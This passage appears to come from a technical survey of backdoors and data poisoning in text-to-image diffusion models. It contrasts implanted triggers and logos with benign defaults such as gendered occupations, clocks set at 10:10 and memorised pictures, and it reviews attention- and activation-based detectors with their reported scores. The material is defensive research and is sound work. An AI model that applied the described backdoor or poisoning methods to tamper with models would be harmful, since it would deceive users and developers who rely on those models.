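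In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) also varied the wording. They asked six open models for portraits of people in five hospital professions, with no adjective or with "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral", and generated 100 images for each combination. They classified the people by hand. All 3,000 nurses were women. The table shows the share of men among surgeons and paramedics, from the wording that produced the fewest men to the one that produced the most.

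| Model | Surgeons who are men | Paramedics who are men |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100% | 99–100% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 100% | 66–100% |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 67–100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90–100% | 20–82% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 75–99% | 21–94% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 5–67% | 0–37% |

Stability depends on the model and the subject. Three models never generated a female surgeon, while in FLUX.1-dev, changing one adjective in the prompt from "beautiful" to "corporate" raised the share of men from 5% to 67%. A threshold chosen on FLUX's images of surgeons would fail on those from Qwen-Image.

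*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) combined five prompt wordings with 20 fixed seeds for 20 occupations and four generations of Stable Diffusion. Between 97% and 100% of the generated programmers were men, depending on the model. Women are 22% of programmers in the United States, so the models don't simply reproduce the workforce. The training pictures may be more skewed than the workforce, and guidance may then exaggerate the imbalance. The study used only one guidance scale, so it can't separate these explanations.

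The study also reports that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. On average, the standard deviation of the share of men across the five wordings rose from 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But with only 20 images per wording, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 11 points. The 62-point swing for FLUX's surgeons is much firmer evidence that wording matters, because each percentage comes from 100 images.

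Closed models have such defaults too. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found men in 93.0% of images for stereotypically male professions and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. In a small test by Gupta and Brown, GPT-image-1 drew men in about two thirds of 100 images for five strongly stereotyped occupations, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models.

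### Clocks at ten past ten

Image models use a gender default when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Clocks provide a stronger test, because models can default to 10:10 even when the prompt asks for another time. They probably learned this default from advertising photographs, which usually show watches at 10:10.

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 models for three identical clocks in a row, without specifying a time. In 67% of the 276 images, all three clocks showed 10:10. He then asked 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in three ways: in digits, with a description of where each hand should point, and with that description plus a drawing of the three dials. Each model made nine images per condition, except that two couldn't use the drawing.

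| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | Not applicable | 69% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hand positions in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 2% |

Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 each drew 81 clocks without the drawing, and every clock showed 10:10, even though the prompt gave a different time for 54 of the 81. By contrast, two GPT 2.5 models drew every requested time correctly. AI readers judged the images without being given the model or the requested time, and the two main readers agreed on 96.0% of the clocks. Both could still have made the same errors, and nobody has yet checked a random sample of the clocks on which they agreed.

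The models that don't follow the text can often draw times other than 10:10. With the drawing attached, MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct images to nine out of nine. In an earlier trial, some models printed the requested time on the dial or in a date window while the hands stayed at 10:10.

In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between what a model can draw and what it draws from text. In four standard models, fewer than 1% of clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time (one minute for the minute hand). When they trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 to accept the angles of the hands directly, accuracy rose to 63–78%, depending on who or what read the clocks.

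*BlackMirror* would miss a wrong time on a clock, because its object lists for the prompt and the image both contain one. A detector that also tracked attributes would probably flag it. For Flux.2 Max, the wrong time is as stable as any backdoor in the previous section, but nobody has suggested that anyone implanted it.

Seeing a stable deviation in five new images therefore reveals little about its origin. A backdoor that works 98% of the time is about 29 times as likely to appear in all five as a benign deviation that appears 50% of the time, but only 1.05 times as likely as a default that appears 97% of the time. Ten images would raise the second ratio only to 1.11. More images can rule out unstable deviations but hardly help distinguish a backdoor from a strong default. Such defaults may contribute to the false positive rate of about 15% in *BlackMirror*, but *BlackMirror* doesn't test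 this.

### Memorised pictures

Memorisation can make a whole picture stable. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes models that, given a caption from their training data, generate a near-identical copy of the picture paired with it, even when the seed changes.

Duplicated training pictures are one reason a model can return the same picture for every seed. In the earlier example, 100 different pictures shared the caption "horse", so different seeds could produce different pictures. If the training set instead contains 100 copies of one picture with the same unusual caption, a faithful model can return only that picture. A caption that occurs once usually has a weaker effect, because the model trains on it rarely and relies more on what it learned from similar captions.

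Researchers can create memorised prompts for experiments by duplicating training pictures. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) describes a fine-tuning set with 200 pictures repeated 50 times each and 20,000 ordinary ones. Copies of the 200 pictures make up a third of the training examples.

Meaningless text can also become associated with memorised pictures. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) studied a model that generates chest X-rays from medical reports, some of which contain blanks where private details were removed. One prompt with such blanks produced nearly the same X-ray for every seed, and according to the paper, the blanks increase the risk of memorisation. The blanks resemble a trigger but are a side effect of protecting patients' privacy.

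#### How a detector recognises them

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use a quantity that guidance already requires, the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise has a large influence on the result. A memorised prompt pulls every starting noise towards the same picture, so the difference tends to be larger. They average its size over $T$ steps:

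$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset)\rVert_2$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished image, $e_p$ the encoded prompt and $e_\emptyset$ an encoded empty prompt. A high $d$ suggests memorisation.

They tested the measure on Stable Diffusion 1 with 500 memorised prompts and 2,000 others that they assumed were not memorised. The alternative in the table needs only the finished images. It generates several images from each prompt with different seeds and compares them using SSCD, a network that measures how similar two images are. The detection rates allow false alarms on 1% of the prompts assumed not to be memorised.

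| Signal | Images per prompt | AUC | Memorised prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between predictions, first step | 1 | 0.960 | 76.0% |
| Difference between predictions, first 10 steps | 1 | 0.989 | 94.4% |
| Difference between predictions, first 10 steps | 4 | 0.998 | 98.2% |
| Similarity of finished images | 4 | 0.878 | 52.5% |
| Similarity of finished images | 16 | 0.934 | 52.3% |
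| Similarity of finished images | 32 | 0.940 | 53.0% |

Comparing finished images detected only about half of the memorised prompts, and using 32 images instead of 4 hardly changed that. One likely reason is that some prompts reproduce only part of a training picture, with different colours or styles. Whole-image similarity can therefore miss memorised content for the same reason it misses a backdoor that replaces one object.

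A newer measure, introduced in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026), also accounts for whether the prompt pulls in the direction the model would take without it. With one starting noise and the same 1% limit on false alarms, it detected 93.5% of memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 79.1% in version 2.0, compared with 89.6% and 73.9% for the 2024 method.

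#### Telling them from backdoors

Someone who sees only the images has several clues, none of them conclusive.

A memorised picture usually fits its prompt, because the prompt resembles the picture's original caption. For example, a request for Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa* should produce that wave, whereas a backdoor with one fixed picture usually produces it regardless of the rest of the prompt. But some memorised prompts return a picture that had a different caption in training. Even a suitable picture can contain objects missing from its caption. Those objects would appear as additions with every seed, and a persistence check could easily flag them wrongly as implanted content.

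A tester who finds that one word switches a picture on and off may have found either a backdoor or a memorised caption. Wen and colleagues found that altering the two most influential tokens in a memorised prompt could stop the model from copying the training image, while extensive changes to other words did not. They call the influential ones "trigger tokens", although nobody planted them.

Moving the influential words into unrelated prompts may be a better test. A trigger should bring its content into many new scenes. Earlier work described by Wen and colleagues weakened memorisation by inserting random words, which suggests that a memorised picture would usually disappear in a new scene. But the influential words from a memorised prompt can sometimes reproduce the picture by themselves, and some backdoors weaken in longer prompts, so the two differ in degree. Researchers could measure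 this difference by moving trigger words and the influential words from memorised prompts into the same 100 unrelated prompts and comparing how often the original content returns.

The tester can also search public image collections for the original picture. Finding it with a caption close to the prompt makes memorisation much more likely but does not prove it, because an attacker's pictures may also have entered the model through a public collection.

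### Implanted content without a trigger

Implanted content can appear without a trigger. *Silent Branding Attack*, by Jang, Choi and colleagues, shows that deliberately altered ("poisoned") training data can make a model add a particular logo to ordinary images. The logo appears in varied scenes, such as on a backpack, while the rest of the image still follows the prompt. The researchers tested 14 logos and report high success rates with no noticeable loss of image quality.

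Such a model has no trigger, so searching for one finds nothing. Checking whether the logo persists is also inconclusive. If the logo is common, most prompts will appear suspicious, and the tester may conclude that the detector is too sensitive.

The same kind of addition can arise by accident. Jang and colleagues point out that models fine-tuned on a few pictures of one subject sometimes also learn the background those pictures share. As with the unmentioned rider, the captions leave out the background, so the model can learn to add it even when the prompt doesn't request it. An accidental background and a deliberate logo can have the same presence rate, and the images don't show whether anyone intended the repetition.

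### Poisoning that spreads

Poisoning can also affect prompts that the attacker didn't target. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied models poisoned to produce offensive images for an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a cat". The models also produced offensive content for some other prompts, and the effect was stronger for prompts closer in meaning to the targeted one.

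The altered models also did worse on an ordinary collection of captions. Wu and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. The FID rose significantly, so the generated images had become less like the real ones. But an attacker can limit this increase, so a model with a nearly normal FID may still have been altered. For one target, a stealthier version of the attack raised the FID by 82% less than the basic version did.

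Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked for similar damage in models with altered text encoders. They compared the altered encoder $f_{\text{bd}}$ with the clean one $f_{\text{clean}}$ by measuring how far each prompt's encoding had moved:

$$\text{drift}(x) = 1 - \cos\left(f_{\text{clean}}(x), f_{\text{bd}}(x)\right)$$

The score is 0 if the direction of the encoding hasn't changed. None of the prompts in the table contained the trigger. The ratio compares the average drift for prompts related to the backdoor's target with the average for unrelated prompts.

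| What the backdoor produces | Drift ratio |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 |
| Blurry style | 3.17 |
| Dog | 1.50 |

The drift also affected the images. A clean model drew "a black and white photo of a cat" correctly, but the altered model drew it in colour. The backdoor was meant to produce black-and-white images when its trigger appeared, but it also damaged the model's response to ordinary requests for that style. Someone looking for black-and-white images that nobody had requested would have missed this effect, which is closer to an omission.

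Chen and Zhu measured how well the images matched the prompts, using a separate, clean version of CLIP and the same seeds for both models. For some prompts related to black-and-white images, the score fell by 0.10, about a third of its usual level. Scores for unrelated prompts hardly changed, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant ($t=-3.61$, $p<0.001$). An average over general captions can hide such a drop because few of them describe black-and-white pictures. Earlier work had found an overall drop of only about 0.02.

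For the dog backdoor, related and unrelated prompts did not differ significantly ($p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu argue that the worst-affected related prompts still show real damage, but the evidence is weak. At the fifth percentile, the score fell by 0.026 for related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones. At the first percentile, unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

Such weak side effects resemble ordinary deviations, as do the extra mismatches in the induced-bias experiment by Vice and colleagues. Some implanted content also varies enough to make it harder to detect, even when the attack works as intended.

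### Evidence of where content came from

Outputs alone may not reveal the origin of a stable deviation. Other evidence can help, especially a version of the model from before the suspected tampering.

#### A trusted earlier version

The tester can run the same prompts and seeds on both versions and compare how often the content appears. If Flux.2 Max draws clocks at 10:10 both before and after someone fine-tunes it, the fine-tuning didn't introduce the pattern. If a logo appears in 40 of 100 images from the new version and 20 of 100 from the old one, the difference is about three standard errors, assuming the images are independent, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

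A real change isn't necessarily malicious, because retraining can also change benign defaults a lot. In the study by Gupta and Brown, the share of pilots drawn as men rose from between 80% and 88% in the three older versions of Stable Diffusion to 98% in version 3 Medium. The share of teachers drawn as men fell from between 76% and 83% to 45%.

It therefore helps to add a third model with ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and Zhu did this when they compared image scores, using a clean encoder fine-tuned on general captions. For a suspected logo, the third model should be fine-tuned on similar pictures, but not the suspicious ones. If the logo appears only in the suspect model, the suspicious pictures are the likely cause.

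The comparison works only if the earlier version is the suspect model's ancestor. To check this, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, look for prompts that give nearly the same image for every seed in one model but not in independently trained models. They find many of these prompts among the training examples that the model fits unusually well. In their experiments, the effect remains detectable after fine-tuning, so it can help identify a model's ancestor. These prompts are another case of stable content in an untampered model.

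When no earlier version is available, comparing models from different developers can provide weaker evidence. One attacker is unlikely to have made dozens of models draw clocks set to 10:10. Shared training data is a more plausible explanation, although a poisoned public dataset could also affect several models.

#### Training records

Records of the training pictures and captions can show how an association arose. Many copies of one picture point to memorisation. A logo that recurs in one contributor's pictures but is not mentioned in the captions is more suspicious. Jang and colleagues designed their logos to be hard to notice in any single picture, so the tester has to search the whole collection for repeated patterns.

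Even a clear pattern may have an innocent explanation, such as a contributor who photographed a company event. The files' dates and sources matter, as do any signs of editing. Researchers can also retrain the model without the suspicious pictures, which shows whether those pictures caused the deviation but not why someone added them. Retraining is realistic for a small fine-tuned model but very expensive for a large one trained from scratch.

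#### Changing one word

A small change that removes the content completely is useful evidence if the changed word has no obvious connection to the content. It makes sense that "corporate" affects how FLUX draws a surgeon, but it's much harder to explain why a stray character would make a photograph black-and-white. The blanks in the X-ray reports are a reason not to treat such a connection as proof, because they are meaningless text and their effect was accidental.

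The table shows what each kind of evidence would probably reveal in typical cases, based on the mechanisms above rather than on measured results.

| Deviation | In a trusted earlier version | In the training records | When one word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse drawn as a woman | Usually present | A similar imbalance across many sources | Usually persists |
| Memorised picture | Present if that version learned from the same copies | Many copies of one picture | Disappears if the word is influential |
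| Backdoor | Absent | Altered examples, if the attack used training data | Disappears if the word is the trigger |
| Logo without a trigger | Absent | The same logo in many pictures | Persists |

The word test can't distinguish a model's default image of a nurse from an implanted logo, or a memorised picture from a backdoor. Comparing the model with a trusted earlier version does distinguish them, provided that the earlier version was trained on the same duplicated pictures. Without a trusted earlier version, the training records are the best evidence, but an attack that altered the model directly may leave no trace in them.

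## What the model's internal signals add

A tester who has the model's weights can examine a single run instead of comparing finished pictures, recording the attention maps, each layer's output, the unfinished image and the predicted noise at every denoising step. A backdoor has to act through these quantities, so it may leave detectable traces in them even when the image looks ordinary. Some traces appear within the first few steps, before there is a picture to inspect. These methods require the weights, so outsiders can't use them on a closed commercial service.

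T2IShield, from 2024, is an early detector of this kind. It checks whether the attention maps of different words have the same structure, which happens when a trigger overrides the whole prompt. It works well when a backdoor changes the entire picture, but much less well when the backdoor changes one object.

### Attention that changes too slowly

In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure how quickly attention changes from step to step. They focus on the end token, which CLIP adds after the prompt and which serves as its summary. The end token's attention map changes faster than the average map of the other tokens when the prompt is harmless, but more slowly when the prompt contains a backdoor trigger. The researchers suggest that attention normally moves from the end token to the important words, and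 that a backdoor delays this.

Let $M_i^t$ be the attention map of token $i$ at step $t$, and let the end token be number $L$. The simpler of their two methods, DAA-I, calculates

$$\Delta_i^t = \lVert M_i^{t+1} - M_i^t \rVert_F, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{t=3}^{5}\left[\Delta_L^t - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i<L}\Delta_i^t\right]$$

The norm is the square root of the summed squared differences between two maps. A score of 0.00048 or less raises an alarm. The second method, DAA-S, treats the maps as a network in which similar maps influence one another, and then makes the same comparison.

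For each of five attacks, Wang and colleagues trained six backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four to choose the settings and two for testing. The full collection has 6,500 triggered prompts and 6,500 harmless ones, which are the same prompts without the trigger. The researchers discarded triggered prompts whose images didn't show the backdoor's target. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

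| Backdoor | UFID | DAA-I | DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IBA (responds to sentence structure) | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| EvilEdit | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BadT2I | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The big gain over UFID, which compares finished images, was on IBA. On BadT2I, both new methods did worse than UFID and not much better than guessing.

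For Rickrolling, detection improved with prompt length and was almost perfect above 60 tokens. Wang and colleagues kept only triggered prompts in which the backdoor worked, so their result doesn't measure how often a backdoor fails in a long prompt. It therefore doesn't contradict the finding by Chew and colleagues that long prompts weaken several backdoors.

DAA needs only five or six denoising steps and took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 47 seconds for UFID with 15 images.

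### Removing one word at a time

NaviT2I (Zhai, Li and colleagues, *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, ICCV 2025) looks for a word with a disproportionate influence on the model. It blanks out each word in the prompt in turn and measures how much the activity of the model's layers changes in the first denoising step.

In the example prompt "TRIGGER a dog sleeping on a red sofa", TRIGGER stands for whatever activates the backdoor. The program skips "a" and "on" because a backdoor that responded to such common words would activate constantly. It runs the first step six times with the same starting noise, once with the full prompt and once with each of the five remaining words blanked out.

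For each blanked word $k$, it compares the layer outputs with those for the full prompt, averages the absolute differences within each layer and adds up the layers. The result is $\delta_k$. It then divides by $D_k$, the distance between the two encoded prompts:

$$a_k = \frac{\delta_k}{D_k}$$

The division is there because removing "dog" changes the prompt's meaning a lot, so a large change in activity would be normal. The numbers here are invented.

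| Blanked word | Change in activity, $\delta_k$ | Change in encoded prompt, $D_k$ | Ratio, $a_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIGGER | 12.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| dog | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| sleeping | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| red | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| sofa | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

The score is the largest ratio divided by the average of the ratios below the 75th percentile. Here the 75th percentile is 1.2, and the ratios below it, for "sleeping", "red" and "sofa", average 1.0, so the score is 3.0. Without the trigger, and with the other ratios unchanged, the score would be 1.2.

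The threshold is the mean score of harmless prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations of those scores. If the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.25, the threshold is 1.7, and the program flags only the prompt with the trigger.

If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, this rule wrongly flags about 11.5% of those prompts, because their scores lie more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless prompts but miss more triggers.

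Zhai and colleagues tested eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, mostly on 1,000 captions from COCO, half of them with a trigger added. The AUC was at least 0.97 for six backdoors, 0.90 for one with a whole sentence as its trigger, and 0.86 for EvilEdit. Average accuracy was lower, at 89.3%, partly because of the threshold. On one version of Rickrolling, the scores separated prompts with the trigger from harmless ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.999), but accuracy was only 91.2%. If all the errors were false alarms, the program flagged nearly 18% of the harmless prompts.

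The researchers use the first step because the prompt has the most influence while the image is still mostly noise. They illustrate this by switching between a triggered and a harmless prompt during a single generation. In their examples, the earlier prompt determined whether the backdoor's target appeared, even when it was used for fewer steps. Early prompts also determined whether the image of the howling wolf included a moon, so this timing isn't specific to backdoors.

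### Turning attention up and down

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, from April 2026, introduces a detector called SET that disturbs the model's attention and measures the reaction. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R^{\lambda} = \text{softmax}\left(\lambda\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $V$ contains the value vectors, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the normal result. Suppose the word "cat" scores 0.4 higher than "dog" at some location, which gives weights of 60% and 40%. With $\lambda = 7$, the weights become 94% and 6%. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they become 52% and 48%.

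For each of five factors $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 20, SET measures the mean squared difference between $R^\lambda$ and $R^1$ in selected layers during the first five steps. A small network learns from 1,000 harmless prompts what these differences normally look like, and SET flags a prompt if its differences fall too far outside the normal range.

The theoretical argument for SET is weak. It shows that when the factor $\lambda$ is close to 1, the average difference grows roughly as $\Gamma(\lambda - 1)^2$, and that harmless and triggered prompts are separable if they have different values of $\Gamma$. But it assumes that the values differ, and SET uses factors far from 1, so support for the method has to come from the experiments.

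Across five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average AUC was 0.95, with 0.93 for IBA and 0.83 for EvilEdit. Accuracy for those two was only about 65%, so the learned threshold was badly placed.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. The average AUC was 0.95 with 1,000 harmless training prompts, but 0.62 with 800 and 0.45 with 1,200. It was also 0.95 with the first five denoising steps, but 0.42 and 0.68 with the settings labelled 3 and 7. An AUC below 0.5 means that triggered prompts tended to look more normal than harmless ones. It's hard to see why 200 extra training prompts would lower the AUC that far, unless the default settings happen to suit these particular backdoors. A tester facing an unknown backdoor has no triggered prompts for tuning the settings.

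The EvilEdit test is also weak because all of its triggered prompts mention a cat, while its harmless prompts are randomly chosen captions. A detector could get some of the answers right by responding to the mention of a cat.

### Departures from the normal path

In September 2026, Li and colleagues (not the team behind *BlackMirror*) took a more general approach in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*. Their method, NDDL, learns how generation normally proceeds and looks for departures from it.

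1. At each step, the program summarises the attention maps, the unfinished image and the predicted noise as a list of numbers, $r_t$. The list includes how concentrated the attention is and how much fine detail the unfinished image contains.
2. A network trained only on harmless prompts predicts the next list, $\hat{r}_{t+1}$.
3. The program calculates the error, where $d$ is the length of the list:

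$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1} - \hat{r}_{t+1}\rVert_2^2$$

4. It averages the errors over short windows of steps and takes the highest average as the score. One average over the whole run could hide a brief departure.

A simple bound shows when this should work. Suppose the network's prediction error for normal behaviour is never more than $\eta$, and the backdoor pushes the process off its normal path by $\delta$. The error for a triggered prompt is then at least $\delta - \eta$, so the errors for normal and triggered prompts can't overlap if $\delta$ is more than twice $\eta$. But the bound doesn't depend on what caused the push, so an unusual harmless prompt that the network predicts badly would look just as suspicious.

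Li and colleagues tested five attacks using real users' prompts from DiffusionDB. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99. Combining the signals seems to help a great deal. On BadT2I, attention, the unfinished image and the predicted noise each gave an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.63 alone, but 0.99 together.

For NDDL, the middle of the process (steps 16 to 30 of 50) was the most informative and the beginning the least, whereas the other three methods rely on the early steps. This is possibly because those methods measure how the prompt enters the model, which happens early, while NDDL measures the consequences, which take time to build up.

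Internal signals can also help testers find the responsible word. NDDL replaces each word with several bland ones, such as "the" or "some", and checks how far the score falls. It identified the complete trigger in 98.8% of prompts when the trigger was one token and in 89.2% when it was a sentence. NaviT2I's rates in the same test were 96.8% and 81.5%. Testers can try a suspicious word in other prompts, which they can't do with a list of unexpected objects.

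### Why scores from different papers don't line up

NDDL's AUC of 0.99 and NaviT2I's 0.97 come from different papers, so they don't show that NDDL is better. Each team reran older detectors, and their results for the same detector and attack differ widely. Each column in this table lists the AUCs reported in one paper.

| Detector and backdoor | Wang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues | *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | Li and colleagues (NDDL) |
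|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID on Rickrolling | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| UFID on BadT2I | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| NaviT2I on EvilEdit | Not tested | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| DAA-S on BadT2I | 0.61 | Not tested | 0.97 | Not tested |
| DAA-S on IBA | 0.98 | Not tested | 0.78 | Not tested |

(Zhai and colleagues tested two versions of Rickrolling and two of BadT2I. The table uses the Rickrolling version that redirects the whole prompt and the BadT2I version with a one-token trigger.)

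Part of the variation comes from the backdoors, because papers use the same attack name for different targets and training settings. BadT2I inserts an object in one paper and alters a patch of the image in another. The detectors' settings also differed. UFID compared 15 images per prompt in Wang and colleagues' paper but four in Zhai and colleagues' paper.

The choice of prompts can also affect a detector's score. EvilEdit often fails on ordinary captions, so Zhai and colleagues kept only the triggered prompts that activated the backdoor. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* mentions no such filter in its description of the data. If many of its triggered prompts did not activate the backdoor, a detector would have little to detect, which could explain why NaviT2I scored 0.71 there instead of 0.86.

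Papers also report different measures. Accuracy and F1 depend on the detection threshold, but AUC does not. When Wang and colleagues ran UFID on IBA, it had an AUC of 0.66 but an F1 of 0, because it detected nothing at the chosen threshold.

Comparisons within one paper are safer. In the tests of *BlackMirror*, Li and colleagues included several detectors with access to the model's internals, among them NaviT2I and T2IShield:

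| Detector | What it uses | Mean F1 | Mean false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BlackMirror* | Images | 89.46 | 15.09% |
| NaviT2I | Layer activity | 87.14 | 9.27% |
| UFID | Images | 72.29 | 48.78% |
| T2IShield | Attention maps | 47.31 | 45.30% |

Access to the model's internals doesn't guarantee good results, since T2IShield had it and did worst overall. NaviT2I raised fewer false alarms than *BlackMirror* but had a slightly lower F1. The published percentages suggest that the tests had about 216 harmless prompts in total, which would mean roughly 20 false alarms for NaviT2I and 33 for *BlackMirror*. Chance alone could just about produce a difference of that size.

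### Models other than Stable Diffusion

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Stable Diffusion family. Wang and colleagues moved a tampered text encoder from version 1.4 into version 1.5 and into Realistic Vision, a fine-tuned model in the same family, and detection still worked well. The main results for SET come only from version 1.4.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a stronger test because it uses joint attention. Zhai and colleagues tried two versions of Rickrolling on it. NaviT2I had an AUC of 0.999 for the version that redirects the whole prompt, but only 0.83 for the one that changes the style. UFID was close to guessing on both, which the researchers attribute to the model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. T2IShield couldn't run because it needs the attention maps of the older design. In a separate test with Rickrolling, NDDL had an AUC of 0.93 and NaviT2I 0.83.

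NDDL also exceeded 97% accuracy on every attack in Stable Diffusion XL. Li and colleagues report that results on PixArt-α, the only model in these four studies outside the Stable Diffusion family, were similar to those on Stable Diffusion 3.5. None of the studies tested FLUX, Qwen-Image or autoregressive models. DAA may be especially hard to transfer because it depends on one summary token. In Qwen-Image, several formatting tokens receive most of the attention, and a tester would first have to find out which of them, if any, behaves like CLIP's end token.

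### Ordinary prompts and benign deviations

The harmless prompts in these tests are triggered prompts with the trigger removed (DAA), COCO captions (NaviT2I and SET) and users' prompts from DiffusionDB (NDDL). None of the four teams chose its harmless prompts for their tendency to produce strong benign deviations, such as fixed defaults, memorised pictures or crowded scenes with missing objects. The results therefore show that triggered prompts differ from ordinary ones, but not that implanted content differs from benign deviations.

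Some benign deviations must have been present, because COCO captions often name several objects, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both objects in only 40% of images when Marioriyad and colleagues asked for two. NaviT2I still separated most triggered captions from harmless ones, so ordinary omissions probably don't often cause false alarms.

Failures on rarer cases could go unnoticed. If 5 of 500 harmless prompts returned memorised pictures and a detector wrongly flagged all five, its false positive rate would rise by only one percentage point, and the paper would still report an excellent result.

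Wen and colleagues found that a few influential tokens control many memorised pictures. NaviT2I looks for tokens with disproportionate influence, so it might well flag a memorised caption as a trigger. NDDL could have a similar problem if a memorised prompt makes generation deviate from its usual path. Crowded scenes may be more of a problem for DAA and SET, because competing objects also change how attention is distributed.

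Internal signals may be more useful for fixed defaults. A nurse drawn as a woman in every image would pass any persistence check, but the word "nurse" may affect the model's layers no more than "teacher" does. Clocks stuck at 10:10 are similar, since the model is processing the prompt as usual. A detector trained on harmless prompts would probably treat both as normal. If so, internal signals could clear the deviations that are hardest to clear from images alone.

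Researchers could test these predictions by running the existing detectors on the 500 memorised prompts that Wen and colleagues used, on requests for clocks and nurses, and on prompts that name two similar animals. They would need to use both a tampered model and its untampered original, and to report the false positive rate for each group of prompts separately.
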